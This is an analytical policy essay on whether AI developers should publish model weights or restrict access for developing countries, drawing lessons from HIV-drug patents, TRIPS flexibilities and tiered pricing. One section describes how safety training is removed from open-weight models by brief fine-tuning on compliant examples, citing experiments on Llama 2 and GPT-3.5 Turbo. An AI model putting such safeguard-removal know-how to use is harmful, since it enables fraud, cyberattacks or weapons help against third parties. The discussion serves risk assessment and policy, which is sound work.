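# Sharing AI models with developing countries while limiting proliferation risk: lessons from essential medicines

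## Open AI models, essential medicines and the terms of the comparison

An organisation that has trained a capable AI model must decide who may use it, unless its government decides first. The main options are to publish the model's weights, offer the model as a service over the internet, limit access to a short list of users, or keep the model private. Poorer countries have a large stake in this decision because few institutions there could pay to train such a model. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts.

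Health ministries met a similar problem in the late 1990s, when a few companies owned the new HIV drugs and most of the people who needed them lived in countries that could not afford them. Governments, companies and campaigners have since tried many ways of getting such medicines to poorer countries while leaving the owners some control. Their record is probably the closest thing we have to evidence on how sharing AI models might go. But the comparison fails in several ways, most seriously because leaked medicines and leaked AI models harm different people.

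### Four ways to release a model

Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Developers who publish weights often withhold the training data and much of the code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. For this reason, *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues that calling such models "open source", as many people do, overstates their transparency.

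When a model's weights are published, a health ministry can run it on its own servers, so patient records never leave the building and the model keeps working where the internet connection is poor. A university can train it further (fine-tuning) on a language the developer ignored. A local company can build a product on it at a fraction of the cost of starting from scratch. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists all these benefits, but also notes that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and adapt. The paper presents this as an obstacle to criminals, but it is just as much an obstacle to a university in Malawi.

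The developer keeps very little control. A licence can forbid certain uses, but it is hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence expressly prohibited.

Hosted access means using a model over the internet while it stays on the servers of its developer or a cloud provider. The user needs only an ordinary computer, an internet connection and a way to pay. Some developers let customers fine-tune a hosted model without giving them the weights. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, say the host can monitor use, limit the volume of requests, investigate abuse, update the safeguards, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. Once somebody has downloaded the weights, the developer can do none of this to that copy.

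The same powers make hosted access precarious for users. In June 2026 the US government told the American developer Anthropic to suspend access to two of its Claude models for any foreign national "whether inside or outside the United States". Anthropic then withdrew the models, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pulls its most advanced AI models, including Mythos* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* that some early testers, including Cisco, kept a preview version, while the European Union's cybersecurity agency lost its access. The US government later lifted the controls, but a ministry in a small economy should not expect more secure access than an EU agency had.

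Anthropic had already tried the selected-user option with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding security flaws in software. About 50 organisations received it in April 2026. In June the company extended the programme to roughly 150 more, each of which had to meet security requirements (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The launch partners named in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* are mostly large American companies such as Apple, Google and JPMorganChase. Organisations on such a list in effect get hosted access with extra conditions, while all others are refused access.

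A developer that withholds a model gives outsiders no access to it and keeps full control of that model, but has no control over rival models. At the start of 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. Theft of the weights could also end the developer's control of its own model, although the report identified no confirmed, publicly documented case up to December 2025.

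Tse and colleagues observe that a developer can always open a closed model later but cannot reverse an open release. This gives a cautious developer good reason to start with a closed model, but the people waiting for an open one are worse off in the meantime.

### Patents, trade secrets and essential medicines

A patent is a legal right to stop others from making, using, selling or importing an invention for a limited time. In exchange, the inventor has to publish how the invention works. Each country grants its own patents, so a drug can be under patent in South Africa but legal for anyone to copy in India.

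The law protects a trade secret, unlike a patented invention, because its owner has kept it hidden. The main international rules on both patents and trade secrets are in TRIPS, the 1994 World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on intellectual property. Under the agreement, information qualifies for protection as a secret if people in the field do not generally know it, if it has commercial value because they do not, and if the owner has taken reasonable steps to guard it. Unpublished model weights seem to meet all three conditions, but they no longer meet the first once the developer publishes them.

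Essential medicines are a public-health category, independent of patent status. The World Health Organization's model list (WHO (2025)) defines them as the medicines that satisfy the priority health needs of a population. WHO's experts choose them by disease prevalence, quality of evidence and cost relative to alternatives, with the aim that health systems always have them at prices people can afford. The list dates from 1977. It now contains 523 medicines for adults and 374 for children, and more than 150 countries use it as a basis for public purchasing and insurance, according to PAHO's *WHO updates list of essential medicines to include key cancer, diabetes treatments* (2025). AI models have no equivalent list, so anyone who says that a poorer country needs a particular model has to argue the case from scratch.

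### How HIV drugs became a dispute over access

Before TRIPS, countries could decide whether to allow patents on medicines, and many chose not to. *Driving a decade of change* ('t Hoen, Berger and colleagues, 2011) reports that half of the 98 members of the Paris Convention, the main earlier patent treaty, excluded medicines from product patents. Some richer countries also excluded them. Italy and Sweden began granting such patents only in 1978, and Spain in 1992.

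TRIPS, which every country had to accept to join the WTO, ended that freedom. It required members to offer patents in all fields of technology, lasting at least 20 years from the date of application. Drug companies had lobbied hard for the agreement and developing countries had resisted it, according to *History of the Negotiations of the TRIPS Agreement* (2025) from the South Centre, an intergovernmental body that represents developing countries. The agreement allowed some exceptions, usually known as patent flexibilities. Poorer countries got longer deadlines (India had until 2005), and any government could issue a compulsory licence, which lets somebody make or import a patented product without the owner's consent, normally for a royalty.

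The agreement came into force in 1995. A year later, doctors learned that a combination of drugs could make HIV infection a manageable condition rather than a fatal one. The combination cost $10,000 to $15,000 per patient per year, and around the year 2000 only one in a thousand Africans with HIV was receiving treatment. *Access to Drugs for Treatment of Noncommunicable Diseases* (Bollyky, 2013) says the drug companies had set similar prices everywhere because they feared that cheap sales in poor countries would undercut their sales in rich ones. Relative to average income, the drugs cost more in South Africa in 1998 than in Sweden or the United States. About 10,000 of the almost four million South Africans with HIV had them.

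That same year, 41 drug companies and their trade association sued the South African government over a law meant to make cheaper medicines available. The industry argued that without strong patents nobody would pay for the next generation of drugs. Patients and campaigners answered that the system put profits first and did little to reward research into the diseases of poor countries. Some defenders of patents also pointed out that a number of African countries had no patents on HIV drugs, so patents could hardly be what kept the drugs away. 't Hoen and colleagues reply that most of these countries had no factories either and depended on imports, so a patent in a producing country such as India could cut off supply to scores of others. The reply seems right, and AI also has few producers and many importers.

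The companies dropped the lawsuit in April 2001 after a worldwide outcry. Later that year, WTO members confirmed in the Doha Declaration that governments could use the flexibilities to protect public health.

### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency, has already applied some of this experience to AI. Its *Commercialization pathways* suggests that licences for health AI could allow users to adapt an algorithm to local patterns of disease, or offer better terms for public-health work. How far the analogy holds depends on which features AI models and medicines share.

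Open AI models and essential medicines both cost a great deal to develop and little to copy. Around 2001, a generic version of the HIV drug stavudine (an equivalent from another manufacturer) was priced 34 times lower than the brand in South Africa, but a patent kept it off the market. A drug company gains nothing by turning away a patient who could pay the generic price but never the brand price, as long as the cheaper pills are not diverted to other buyers. The same is true of an AI developer that refuses a university that could never have become a paying customer. This is the economic argument for differentiated access, meaning any arrangement that gives different countries or users different prices, rights or versions of the same product.

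Even here the comparison is loose, because free model weights are less useful on their own than free pills. A pill is ready to take, whereas running a model from its weights requires servers, electricity and engineers. A hosted model also uses computing power with every request.

Diversion is the movement of a product away from the users or market it was meant for. If someone diverts a tenth of a shipment of pills, the other nine tenths still reach the clinics, and whoever took the rest has a limited stock to sell, since each pill can be used only once. Someone who diverts a model's weights file can make unlimited copies, so a single leak can do as much damage as a thousand. The recipient also has less reason to prevent the diversion of a model. A hospital that loses its pills has untreated patients the next morning, but if someone copies its model, the hospital still has the model and may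 never notice.

Another difference is that the owner of a drug patent withholds permission to make the drug, while the developer of a closed model withholds the weights. TRIPS requires a patent application to explain the invention clearly enough for a skilled person to carry it out, so a government can license a manufacturer that already knows, or can work out, what to make. If a government gave its universities permission to use a closed model's weights, the universities would still not have them.

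The analogy fails most seriously on the harm that diversion causes. The usual worry with medicines is that a trader will buy a drug where it is cheap and resell it where it is expensive. For most essential medicines, the drug still works, the buyer still gets treated, and the patent owner loses a sale. When WTO members agreed in 2003 to let countries without factories import generics made under compulsory licences, they attached conditions against diversion. The WTO's *TRIPS and pharmaceutical patents* (2006) gives the purpose of these conditions as avoiding damage to patent systems, particularly in rich countries. Diversion can also harm patients, since diverted opioids kill people and any diverted shipment leaves its intended patients without treatment.

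A diverted AI model can do a different kind of harm. Someone who obtains the weights can remove the safeguards and use the model for fraud, cyberattacks or worse, against people in any country who had no part in the decision to share it. How much of this has happened, and how much public weights add to it, is contested. A drug company that tolerates some leakage from a discount scheme risks its own revenue, which it is entitled to do, but a developer that tolerates leakage of a dangerous model risks other people's security. The developer's consent is therefore not enough to settle the matter, and governments have a legitimate reason to intervene. Unfortunately, a developer can also use this argument to protect its sales while claiming to be concerned about safety.

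Finally, medicines are easier to recall than open models. A manufacturer or regulator can recall a bad batch of medicine. TRIPS also requires countries to let their courts order the destruction of infringing goods, and permits them to have customs officers hold goods suspected of infringing a patent. These measures can't reverse doses already taken, but they do stop further supply. Once a model's weights are published, the most anyone can do is ask hosting sites such as Hugging Face to remove them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers removal a real barrier to casual misuse but a weak one against determined people, who can keep a copy or find one elsewhere. Open models are also harder to repair, because people running their own copies may never install a fix, whereas the host of a closed model can fix a flaw for every user at once.

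### Three tests of an arrangement

An arrangement for sharing a medicine or a model has worked if it passes three tests. The first is reach, meaning that the intended users actually use the product and are not just eligible for it. The second is containment, meaning that diversion has stayed at a tolerable level, which depends on the product. A discount scheme for pills can tolerate a small, steady amount of diversion, but an arrangement for sharing a dangerous model may fail if a single copy is diverted. The third is durability, meaning that the arrangement has outlasted political and commercial pressure, such as a change of government, a trade threat or an owner's regret over lost profits. The tests can conflict, since an owner's power to cut users off helps with containment but is also the main threat to durability.

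In an invented case, a developer gives the health ministry of a low-income country cheap hosted access to a model that helps nurses in 400 rural clinics interpret test results. Two years later, 150 clinics use it every week, and most of the others lack reliable internet. A clerk has sold some logins to a marketing firm, but the developer noticed the unusual traffic and closed the accounts within days. In the third year, the developer's government bans export of the service, and every clinic loses access. The arrangement achieved partial reach and good containment but not durability, so it failed overall.

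If the developer had published the weights instead, no foreign government could have cut off the clinics' access, and clinics without a connection could have used the model too, provided the ministry bought machines able to run it. The harm from copies spreading abroad would have depended on what else the model could do. If it could do little more than interpret test results, the developer would have lost some sales, as a drug company does when its discounted pills are resold in full-price markets. If it was a frontier model, one at or near the highest general capability available at the time, and could also help someone break into the computer systems of a bank or a power grid, publishing it would have helped the nurses but put people at risk in countries with no part in the scheme.

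## What restriction costs developing countries and what public weights put at risk

Nobody has good estimates of how much would-be users lose when a model's weights are withheld, or of how much misuse harms other people when the weights are published. But there is enough evidence to say which benefits depend on having the weights, and when withholding them is likely to prevent much harm.

### AI use in richer and poorer countries

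People in richer countries are still much more likely to use AI. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reports that 27.5% of working-age people in the Global North used it in the first quarter of 2026, against 15.4% in the Global South. The shares rose to 28.8% and 16.2% in the second quarter, according to *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The site says the gap is widening, and in percentage points it did grow, from 12.1 to 12.6. But both shares grew by about 5%, so working-age people in the North were still about 1.8 times as likely to use AI as those in the South.

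These averages combine middle-income countries such as Brazil with low-income countries such as Burundi. In *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?*, Liu, Huang and Wang report that 24% of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT in 2025, compared with 5.8% in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income countries. Since these figures cover only people who are already online, a lack of internet connections can't explain the gap. ChatGPT visits per internet user were also nearly 50 times higher in high-income countries than in low-income ones in May 2025, according to the World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* data page.

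Middle-income countries generated more than 40% of ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025, led by Brazil, India, Indonesia and Viet Nam, according to the World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025). Low-income countries account for less than 1% of ChatGPT use, according to the World Bank's *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026). An arrangement that works well for India may therefore do almost nothing for South Sudan.

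The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) estimates that AI could make workers meaningfully more productive in 16.2% of jobs in developing economies, close to the 18.7% it expects in high-income countries. So the much lower use of AI in developing economies doesn't show that people there would benefit little from it. Private weights can't be the main reason for the lower use, because ChatGPT has always had a free version, and most people in low-income countries who could have used it did not.

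### Price, electricity and computing power

A personal subscription to a leading chatbot has usually cost $20 a month, or $240 a year. That is more than a fifth of the average income in a country at the top of the World Bank's low-income band (about $1,100 a year). In the United States, it is about 0.3%. Free versions avoid this expense but usually limit how much people can use the best models.

Organisations that build their own tools usually pay by the token, a fragment of text roughly the size of a short word, and these prices have fallen sharply. According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), processing a million tokens with a model about as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, cost about $20 in late 2022 and $0.07 two years later. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that the price of reaching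 a given level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. These figures track the price of a fixed level of ability, so they don't show that the newest models are affordable.

Public weights probably help keep down the price of hosted models. The World Bank argues that if anyone can download and run a decent model, the owner of a closed model has to charge less or offer something better. A ministry that never downloads a model could still benefit through lower bills. The size of this effect is unknown, and prices would have fallen anyway as chips and software improved.

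Computing power is much more concentrated than AI use. A 2024 count by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, cited by Gomes, found that only 39 countries had a public cloud region (a cluster of data centres where customers can rent computing). Thirty of those countries offered GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. China and the United States had 49 GPU-equipped regions between them, and the rest of the world had 52. At least 150 members of the United Nations therefore had no public cloud region, so any hosted model their citizens used ran abroad.

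Individual developers are short of chips too. An essay from Brookings, an American think tank, cites a survey of data scientists on Zindi, an African platform for data-science competitions. Only 1% had GPUs on site, and 4% paid for GPUs in the cloud. The other 95% used ordinary laptops or free online tools with tight limits. The essay also puts the cost of an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, at 75% of GDP per person in Kenya. This looks too low, since it implies a price of about $1,500 and the chip has sold for several times that.

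Even a free chip would need reliable power. Only 51.5% of people in Sub-Saharan Africa had electricity in 2022, and the region's countries averaged 87 blackouts a year, compared with one in North America. In South Sudan, Burundi and the Central African Republic, fewer than 13% of people were online.

### A field study in Nairobi

Adoption figures don't measure whether AI helps people. In health care, only 0.2% of articles on AI measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care, according to the World Bank. One of the few large studies comes from Penda Health, a company that has run clinics in Nairobi since 2012. Its clinics are open 24 hours a day, and most patients see clinical officers, who are licensed to do much of a doctor's work.

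*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes how Penda developed its tool, AI Consult. The company first tried software with fixed rules, but it couldn't handle the variety of cases. In February 2024 it introduced a version based on a large language model and checked 100 randomly chosen cases for safety. Penda found that the tool needed to intervene at important moments without overwhelming clinicians with alerts.

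The second version, from January 2025, ran in the background while the clinician filled in the patient's record. It checked the record at key points, such as when the clinician ordered tests, entered a diagnosis or chose a treatment. A green light meant it had found no problem, yellow meant it had a suggestion, and red meant the clinician should look before going on. The clinician always made the final decision. The tool ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which Penda used over the internet. OpenAI staff took part in the study.

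The researchers compared 39,849 visits across 15 clinics, some handled by clinicians with the tool and some by clinicians without it. Independent physicians checked the records of a random sample of more than 5,000 visits for mistakes. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The researchers estimate that if Penda used the tool for all its patients, it would avoid diagnostic errors in about 22,000 visits a year and treatment errors in about 29,000.

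This is a large effect for cheap software, but physicians judged the written records, so better note-taking could account for part of the improvement. The study found no statistically significant difference in whether patients later said they felt better. Penda also had electronic records, reliable connections and managers who coached staff to use the tool, and the gains depended on that coaching. A rural clinic with paper files would probably have benefited much less.

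Computing was almost certainly a small part of the cost. If each visit used 5,000 tokens, 40,000 visits would have cost about $14 in total at the late-2024 price for a GPT-3.5-class model. GPT-4o was better and more expensive, but even at 100 times that price the total would have been $1,400, or less than four cents a visit.

### What a country gains from having the weights

The clinicians in Nairobi got all these benefits without having the weights. A fair estimate of what developing countries lose when weights are restricted should therefore count only the benefits that hosted access can't provide.

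Offline use is the clearest gain from public weights. The World Bank says 2.2 billion people have no internet access. A clinic without a connection cannot use a hosted model, but a small model running on a laptop might help. The laptop has to be cheap and use little power, so the model has to be small, and small models are generally less dangerous. A developer could therefore withhold the weights of its largest model and publish those of a small one, and the offline clinic would lose very little. Small models keep improving, though, so they may not remain less dangerous. Gomes points to Qwen3.5, a family of Chinese models released in February 2026 with compressed versions that people can run on their own machines.

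The need for public weights is less clear-cut for local languages. Hosted models already handle widely spoken languages well, but for a language with little text online, a university may need to train the model at length, in ways that no hosted fine-tuning service allows. The World Bank lists AI Singapore, India's Sarvam AI and South Africa's Lelapa AI among the organisations that publish their own models, so the work does not depend entirely on American or Chinese companies sharing theirs.

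Keeping data in the country requires local computing, which no large cloud company offers in most of the world. A health ministry that cannot legally send patient records abroad therefore needs the model's weights, unless the developer or a partner runs a copy inside the country.

Holding a model's weights also protects a country from losing access to it. When the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users in June 2026, nobody could have deleted a model already on a ministry's own server. Reda Sadki of the Geneva Learning Foundation, which trains health workers, says in *You cannot download a data centre* (2026) that most developing countries cannot control the hardware but could still control the models. A government in that position can at least choose a model, evaluate it and leave its supplier.

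A ministry that gets model weights for free must still pay for servers, power and engineers. A GPU that serves a few hundred requests a day costs almost as much as one in constant use, so low usage makes each request expensive. Hosted access is nearly always cheaper for a small user because a cloud company shares its chips among thousands of customers. The difference matters because high public debt leaves many developing countries little room for expensive AI policies, as Grigorian (2026) notes in *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*.

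Other obstacles to using AI would remain even if a frontier model's weights were published. The main reasons businesses gave the World Bank for not adopting AI were that they knew too little about it and that it cost too much. Governments in poorer countries named skills and connectivity as the main barriers for front-line staff, and poor data as the main barrier in the back office. So for most poor countries today, the immediate loss from private weights is probably modest, provided that hosted access is affordable and lasts. The loss is larger for countries such as India, Brazil and Kenya, which have many engineers who could build on the weights.

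### How people remove safeguards

Developers protect hosted models mainly by training them to refuse dangerous requests and by running separate software that screens what users ask and what the model answers. The screening software stays on the developer's servers, so someone who downloads the weights doesn't get it. The trained refusals come with the weights, but the new holder can train the model further to remove them.

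Retraining works because refusal is a fairly shallow behaviour that developers add after a model has learned from an enormous amount of text. A little extra training on examples where the model complies can undo the refusals while leaving the model's knowledge in place. Gomes cites an experiment by Qi and colleagues (2024) in which training on ten such examples compromised a model's safeguards for less than $0.20. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute found that a few dozen examples and a few minutes could still compromise safeguards, despite attempts to make models resistant to tampering.

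Qi and colleagues broke the safeguards of Meta's open-weight Llama 2 and also those of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that they altered through OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service. Gomes argues from this that restricting weights leaves the underlying weakness untouched. That is true, but a host can still inspect the training examples, test the altered model and close the account, whereas someone with the weights can try as often as they like without anyone knowing.

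Developers can remove dangerous knowledge before release so that an attacker has less to recover by retraining the model. If this precaution fails, they can't take the model back. Hugging Face hosted more than two million models by 2025, many of them modified copies of others, and free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio run compressed models on home computers.

### Tests for misuse, and the lag behind closed models

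An attacker who can get the same help from a search engine or an older model gains nothing from a new one. Researchers use the term "marginal risk" for the danger a release adds beyond what existing tools already pose, and withholding the weights can prevent only that added danger.

OpenAI tried to measure this risk in August 2025, before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the model as a well-resourced attacker might. They made one version as good as possible at tasks relevant to biological weapons, with access to a web browser, and another as good as possible at hacking competitions. Both versions did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" danger threshold in both areas. In biology, the altered model was perhaps slightly better than other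 open-weight models of the time.

This is the right kind of test because it removes the model's safeguards and then compares the model with what attackers already had. But a company was judging its own product, and the result applies only to a model from the summer of 2025. The method can also mislead over time. If each new open-weight model is 10% more dangerous than the last, every release looks acceptable, but after eight releases the danger has more than doubled.

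Closed models were already causing more concern by then. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Those safeguards work only while the developer controls the model. If the report is right that open-weight models trail closed ones by less than a year, they should have matched the general capabilities of those 2025 models during 2026. This doesn't prove that a public model now offers the same help, since its developer may have left dangerous biology out of the training data, but it would be unwise to assume that none does.

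Other estimates of the lag are shorter. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average at about three months, based on a score that combines many benchmarks. Benchmark scores may overstate the abilities of open-weight models, because developers can target well-known tests while their models remain weaker on long, messy tasks like breaking into a company's network. The supply of open models could also shrink. The World Bank finds that the open share of newly released "notable" models has fallen steadily since 2020.

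A developer that withholds its weights can keep its model's level of ability from attackers only until rivals publish an equally capable model. If the lag is four months, withholding delays attackers by about four months. A longer delay would require the rivals to withhold their weights too.

### Who would bear the harm

Poor countries have the most to gain from cheap AI, but some have the weakest defences against its misuse. In 2022 ransomware gangs attacked Costa Rica's finance ministry and then its public health service, and the government declared a national emergency. Costa Rica is far richer and better organised than most developing countries. A poorer government may run old software with no security team, and may take months to restore a system that a London bank would restore in days.

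An engineered disease, like natural ones, would probably do more harm where health systems are weak. The West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–16 killed more than 11,000 people, nearly all of them in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, which had too few doctors and laboratories to contain it early. If releasing a model's weights slightly raised the chance of a deliberate outbreak, it would threaten people in places like these more than people near a well-equipped hospital, even if the attacker lived on another continent.

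Fraud is a more ordinary and more likely risk. A model adapted to write fluent Hausa can explain prescriptions to patients, but scammers can just as easily use it to send those patients messages that appear to come from a bank. Many of the people these messages would reach are new to the internet and have little experience of scams.

The poorest countries are less exposed in one respect, because they have fewer online services for a hacker to break. Defenders can also use public weights, for example to find flaws in their own systems without sending the code to a foreign company. But someone still has to fix those flaws, so a country with few security staff will benefit less from a tool that helps both attackers and defenders.

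Developing countries therefore have an interest in security as well as access. Ghana's government, for example, could reasonably prefer that a particular model stay closed, but at present it has no say in the developer's decision.

### Comparing the harm with the delay

A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights now or in a year has to weigh the harm that waiting would prevent against the benefit that users would lose in the meantime. The harm prevented is the expected harm if the weights are public, minus the harm that attackers would do anyway with other tools. The benefit lost is what users would gain from the weights, minus what they would gain anyway from hosted access or other open models.

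The figures below are invented. They count only benefits to users in developing countries, but harm to anyone.

| Invented figures, in $ million over 12 months | No comparable open model | Comparable open model exists |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm if the developer publishes | 100 | 100 |
| Expected harm if it waits | 30 | 95 |
| **Harm prevented by waiting** | **70** | **5** |
| Benefit if the developer publishes | 60 | 60 |
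| Benefit if it waits | 35 | 48 |
| **Benefit lost by waiting** | **25** | **12** |
| **Net gain from waiting** | **45** | **−7** |

In the first case the developer should wait, because waiting prevents $70 million of harm at a cost of $25 million. In the second, the developer should publish, because a rival has already published a model that is nearly as good for hacking. Waiting would prevent almost no harm, while clinics and universities would still lose something because the rival's model is poor at their languages.

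The existence of a rival model doesn't always justify release, because it makes the new model less useful as well as less harmful. If the rival's model also handled local languages well, users would get $58 million without the new release and would lose only $2 million by waiting. Waiting would be slightly better, by $3 million.

If the rival's model appears after four months, the developer gains $15 million by waiting until then, a third of the $45 million for a full year. Waiting the other eight months would lose it almost $5 million of that gain, so the best plan in this example is to publish after four months.

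The invented figures are convenient because they are moderate. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a $50 billion disaster adds $50 million to the expected harm, which is enough to reverse the result of the second case if the new model creates that chance and the rival's model does not. Nobody can measure such a small probability with any confidence, so people who agree about everything else can reach opposite conclusions by guessing differently about the worst case.

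Measuring benefits in money also undervalues them when the users are poor. A correct diagnosis in a Nairobi clinic may save only a few dollars in costs and lost wages but be worth much more to the patient. Counting healthy years of life instead would give more weight to these benefits, and also to the deaths an engineered disease might cause.

### Does restriction reduce the risk or just move it?

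The main argument for withholding a frontier model's weights is that a developer can end an unnecessary delay but can't undo a dangerous release. Waiting also gives defenders time to fix software before attackers have the same tool. Most users who would benefit can have hosted access in the meantime, as the clinicians in Nairobi did.

Delay does harm, however, because a model that arrives later can't help patients who have already received the wrong treatment. It also helps only those defenders who can use the extra time. When the large companies with early access to Claude Mythos Preview repair widely used software, everyone who installs the updates is safer, but the updates don't fix custom software that a ministry in Lusaka commissioned ten years ago. Hosted access is a good substitute for weights only while it lasts, so in practice the case for withholding weights depends on how good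 and how lasting that access is.

Gomes makes the more basic objection that people who are refused a model look for one elsewhere. Some use unapproved tools, some become more dependent on foreign cloud companies, and some move to suppliers outside Western rules. The total risk may be no lower, and the authorities see less of it. In support, the paper cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. It also cites a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69% knew or suspected that staff were using AI tools their employer had banned.

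This evidence is weaker than it looks. The smuggling case shows that some chips got through, but not how many more would have without the controls. The office workers in the survey used ordinary chatbots that anyone can open in a browser, so the survey is little evidence of whether a criminal could replace a frontier model that nobody has published. DeepSeek R1 is a better example of an available substitute. A Chinese company released it as an open-weight model in January 2025, despite American limits on chip exports, and it was close to the best closed models of the time.

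The displacement argument is most convincing for ordinary users. A health ministry that can't get one company's model will usually take another's, perhaps from a Chinese open-weight developer, and the first company then has no influence over how the ministry uses that model. For attackers, the argument's strength depends on how soon a comparable model becomes public. Until one does, attackers have nothing to switch to, so withholding the weights reduces the risk. Gomes is largely right once a comparable model is available.

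The paper objects to restriction "without governed alternatives". It accepts that subsidised, monitored cloud services could keep more users where someone can check for abuse, though people determined to avoid checks would still leave. It prefers open weights on chips with built-in controls that can verify how people use them, but concedes that older chips without such controls would stay in use for years. Until those chips fall out of use, a developer that withholds its weights can best limit how many users leave for unmonitored models by offering hosted access that poorer countries can afford.

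## Charging poorer countries less

The simplest way to make a product affordable in poorer countries is to charge less for it there, a practice called tiered pricing. Drug companies have sold HIV drugs and vaccines this way for more than two decades, and AI companies now do something similar with subscriptions. Tiered pricing needs no new law or treaty, and the seller keeps its patent or model weights. It can also raise the seller's profit, which probably explains why companies prefer it to most alternatives.

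### Why a lower price can pay

*Differential Pricing for Pharmaceuticals* (Danzon and Towse, 2003) puts research at roughly 30% of the total cost of developing, making and marketing a new drug. The company pays for that research once for the whole world, so supplying one more country costs only what it takes to make and sell the extra pills (the marginal cost). Any price above that leaves the company better off than staying out of the country.

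The best price depends on how buyers react. The elasticity of demand is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. A 1% rise brings in a little more on every unit the company still sells, but loses the whole profit on the units it no longer sells. At the most profitable price the two effects cancel out, which gives the markup rule:

(price − marginal cost) ÷ price = 1 ÷ elasticity of demand

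Suppose a course of treatment costs $10 to make. In a richer country, demand has an elasticity of 1.25, so the markup should be 80% of the price, which makes the price $50. In a poorer country, where many more patients drop out when the price goes up, the elasticity is 5, so the markup should be 20% of the price, which makes the price $12.50.

| Invented figures | Richer country | Poorer country |
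|---|---|---|
| Tiered price | $50 | $12.50 |
| Courses sold | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Profit | $40 million | $5 million |
| Best single price for both | $49 | $49 |
| Courses sold | 1,026,000 | 2,200 |
| Profit | $40 million | $0.08 million |

If the company had to charge one price everywhere, it would choose about $49. Buyers in the richer country would save a dollar each, and almost everyone in the poorer country would go without.

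*Using global demand calibrations to evaluate policy* (Kremer, Snyder and Mashwama, 2019) builds a simple model of world demand for an HIV drug from 2003 data on population, income and infection rates. In the model, a monopolist that had to set one price worldwide would have charged $27,400 and sold to patients in 18 richer countries, about 4% of the people infected.

Some people in rich countries object that tiered pricing makes them pay for everyone else. Danzon and Towse reply that poorer buyers who pay anything above marginal cost help fund research, leaving less for rich buyers to cover. That seems right if the company would otherwise have sold nothing in the poorer country. But if it would have sold in both countries at a single moderate price, tiering raises the price in the richer one and can leave buyers as a whole worse off.

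### When cheap units leak

*Differential Pricing* (Fisher and Syed, 2012) gives three conditions for tiered pricing to work. The seller needs some market power, or customers facing the high price will go to a competitor. It must be able to tell richer buyers from poorer ones. It must also stop people from buying at the low price and reselling at the high one. Drug companies easily meet the first two conditions, but pills are easy to resell because they are small, light and slow to spoil.

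Even a little smuggling can wipe out the gain from selling in a poorer country. In the example above, the company makes $2.50 on each course it sells there, but loses $40 if a trader ships a course to the richer country and it replaces a full-price sale. That loss equals the profit on sixteen sales in the poorer country, so the company would gain nothing from selling there if just over 6% of the cheap supply were diverted this way. Hornbeck, in *Price Discrimination and Smuggling of AIDS Drugs*, concludes that the risk of smuggling kept companies from cutting HIV drug prices in poorer countries as far as they otherwise would have.

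Discounts for poorer countries can lower prices in richer ones even if no pills are resold, because many governments check what other countries pay before agreeing to a price. Spain, for example, could cite a discount given to Kenya in its own negotiations. Danzon and Towse propose confidential rebates to prevent this. The company sells to distributors at the same price everywhere and later refunds part of it to the poorer country's purchasing agency. This leaves traders without cheap stock to resell and hides the discounted price from foreign governments. But other poor countries can't see that price either, so they can't tell whether they are overpaying.

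### Discounts on HIV drugs and vaccines

In May 2000, five drug companies and several United Nations agencies launched a programme to offer African countries cheaper HIV drugs. Glaxo Wellcome, which soon became part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), cut the price of its two-drug pill Combivir in Africa from $16.50 to $2 a day, as HuffPost's *A Tale of Two Vaccines* recounts. Even at the lower price, a year's supply cost $730, more than the average income in Sub-Saharan Africa at the time.

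By October 2003 GSK was charging $273 a year, while the Indian company Cipla sold its version for $197, according to the Taipei Times (2003). Nathan Ford of the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) attributed one of GSK's price cuts to competition from generics.

Moon, Jambert and colleagues (2011), in *A win-win solution?*, tested this explanation against a decade of prices. They cite a review of more than 7,000 purchases by developing countries between 2002 and 2007, in which the tiered price was 23% to 498% higher than the generic price for 15 of 18 HIV drugs. Some of the researchers worked for MSF, which campaigns for generics, but the figures come from purchase records and published price lists.

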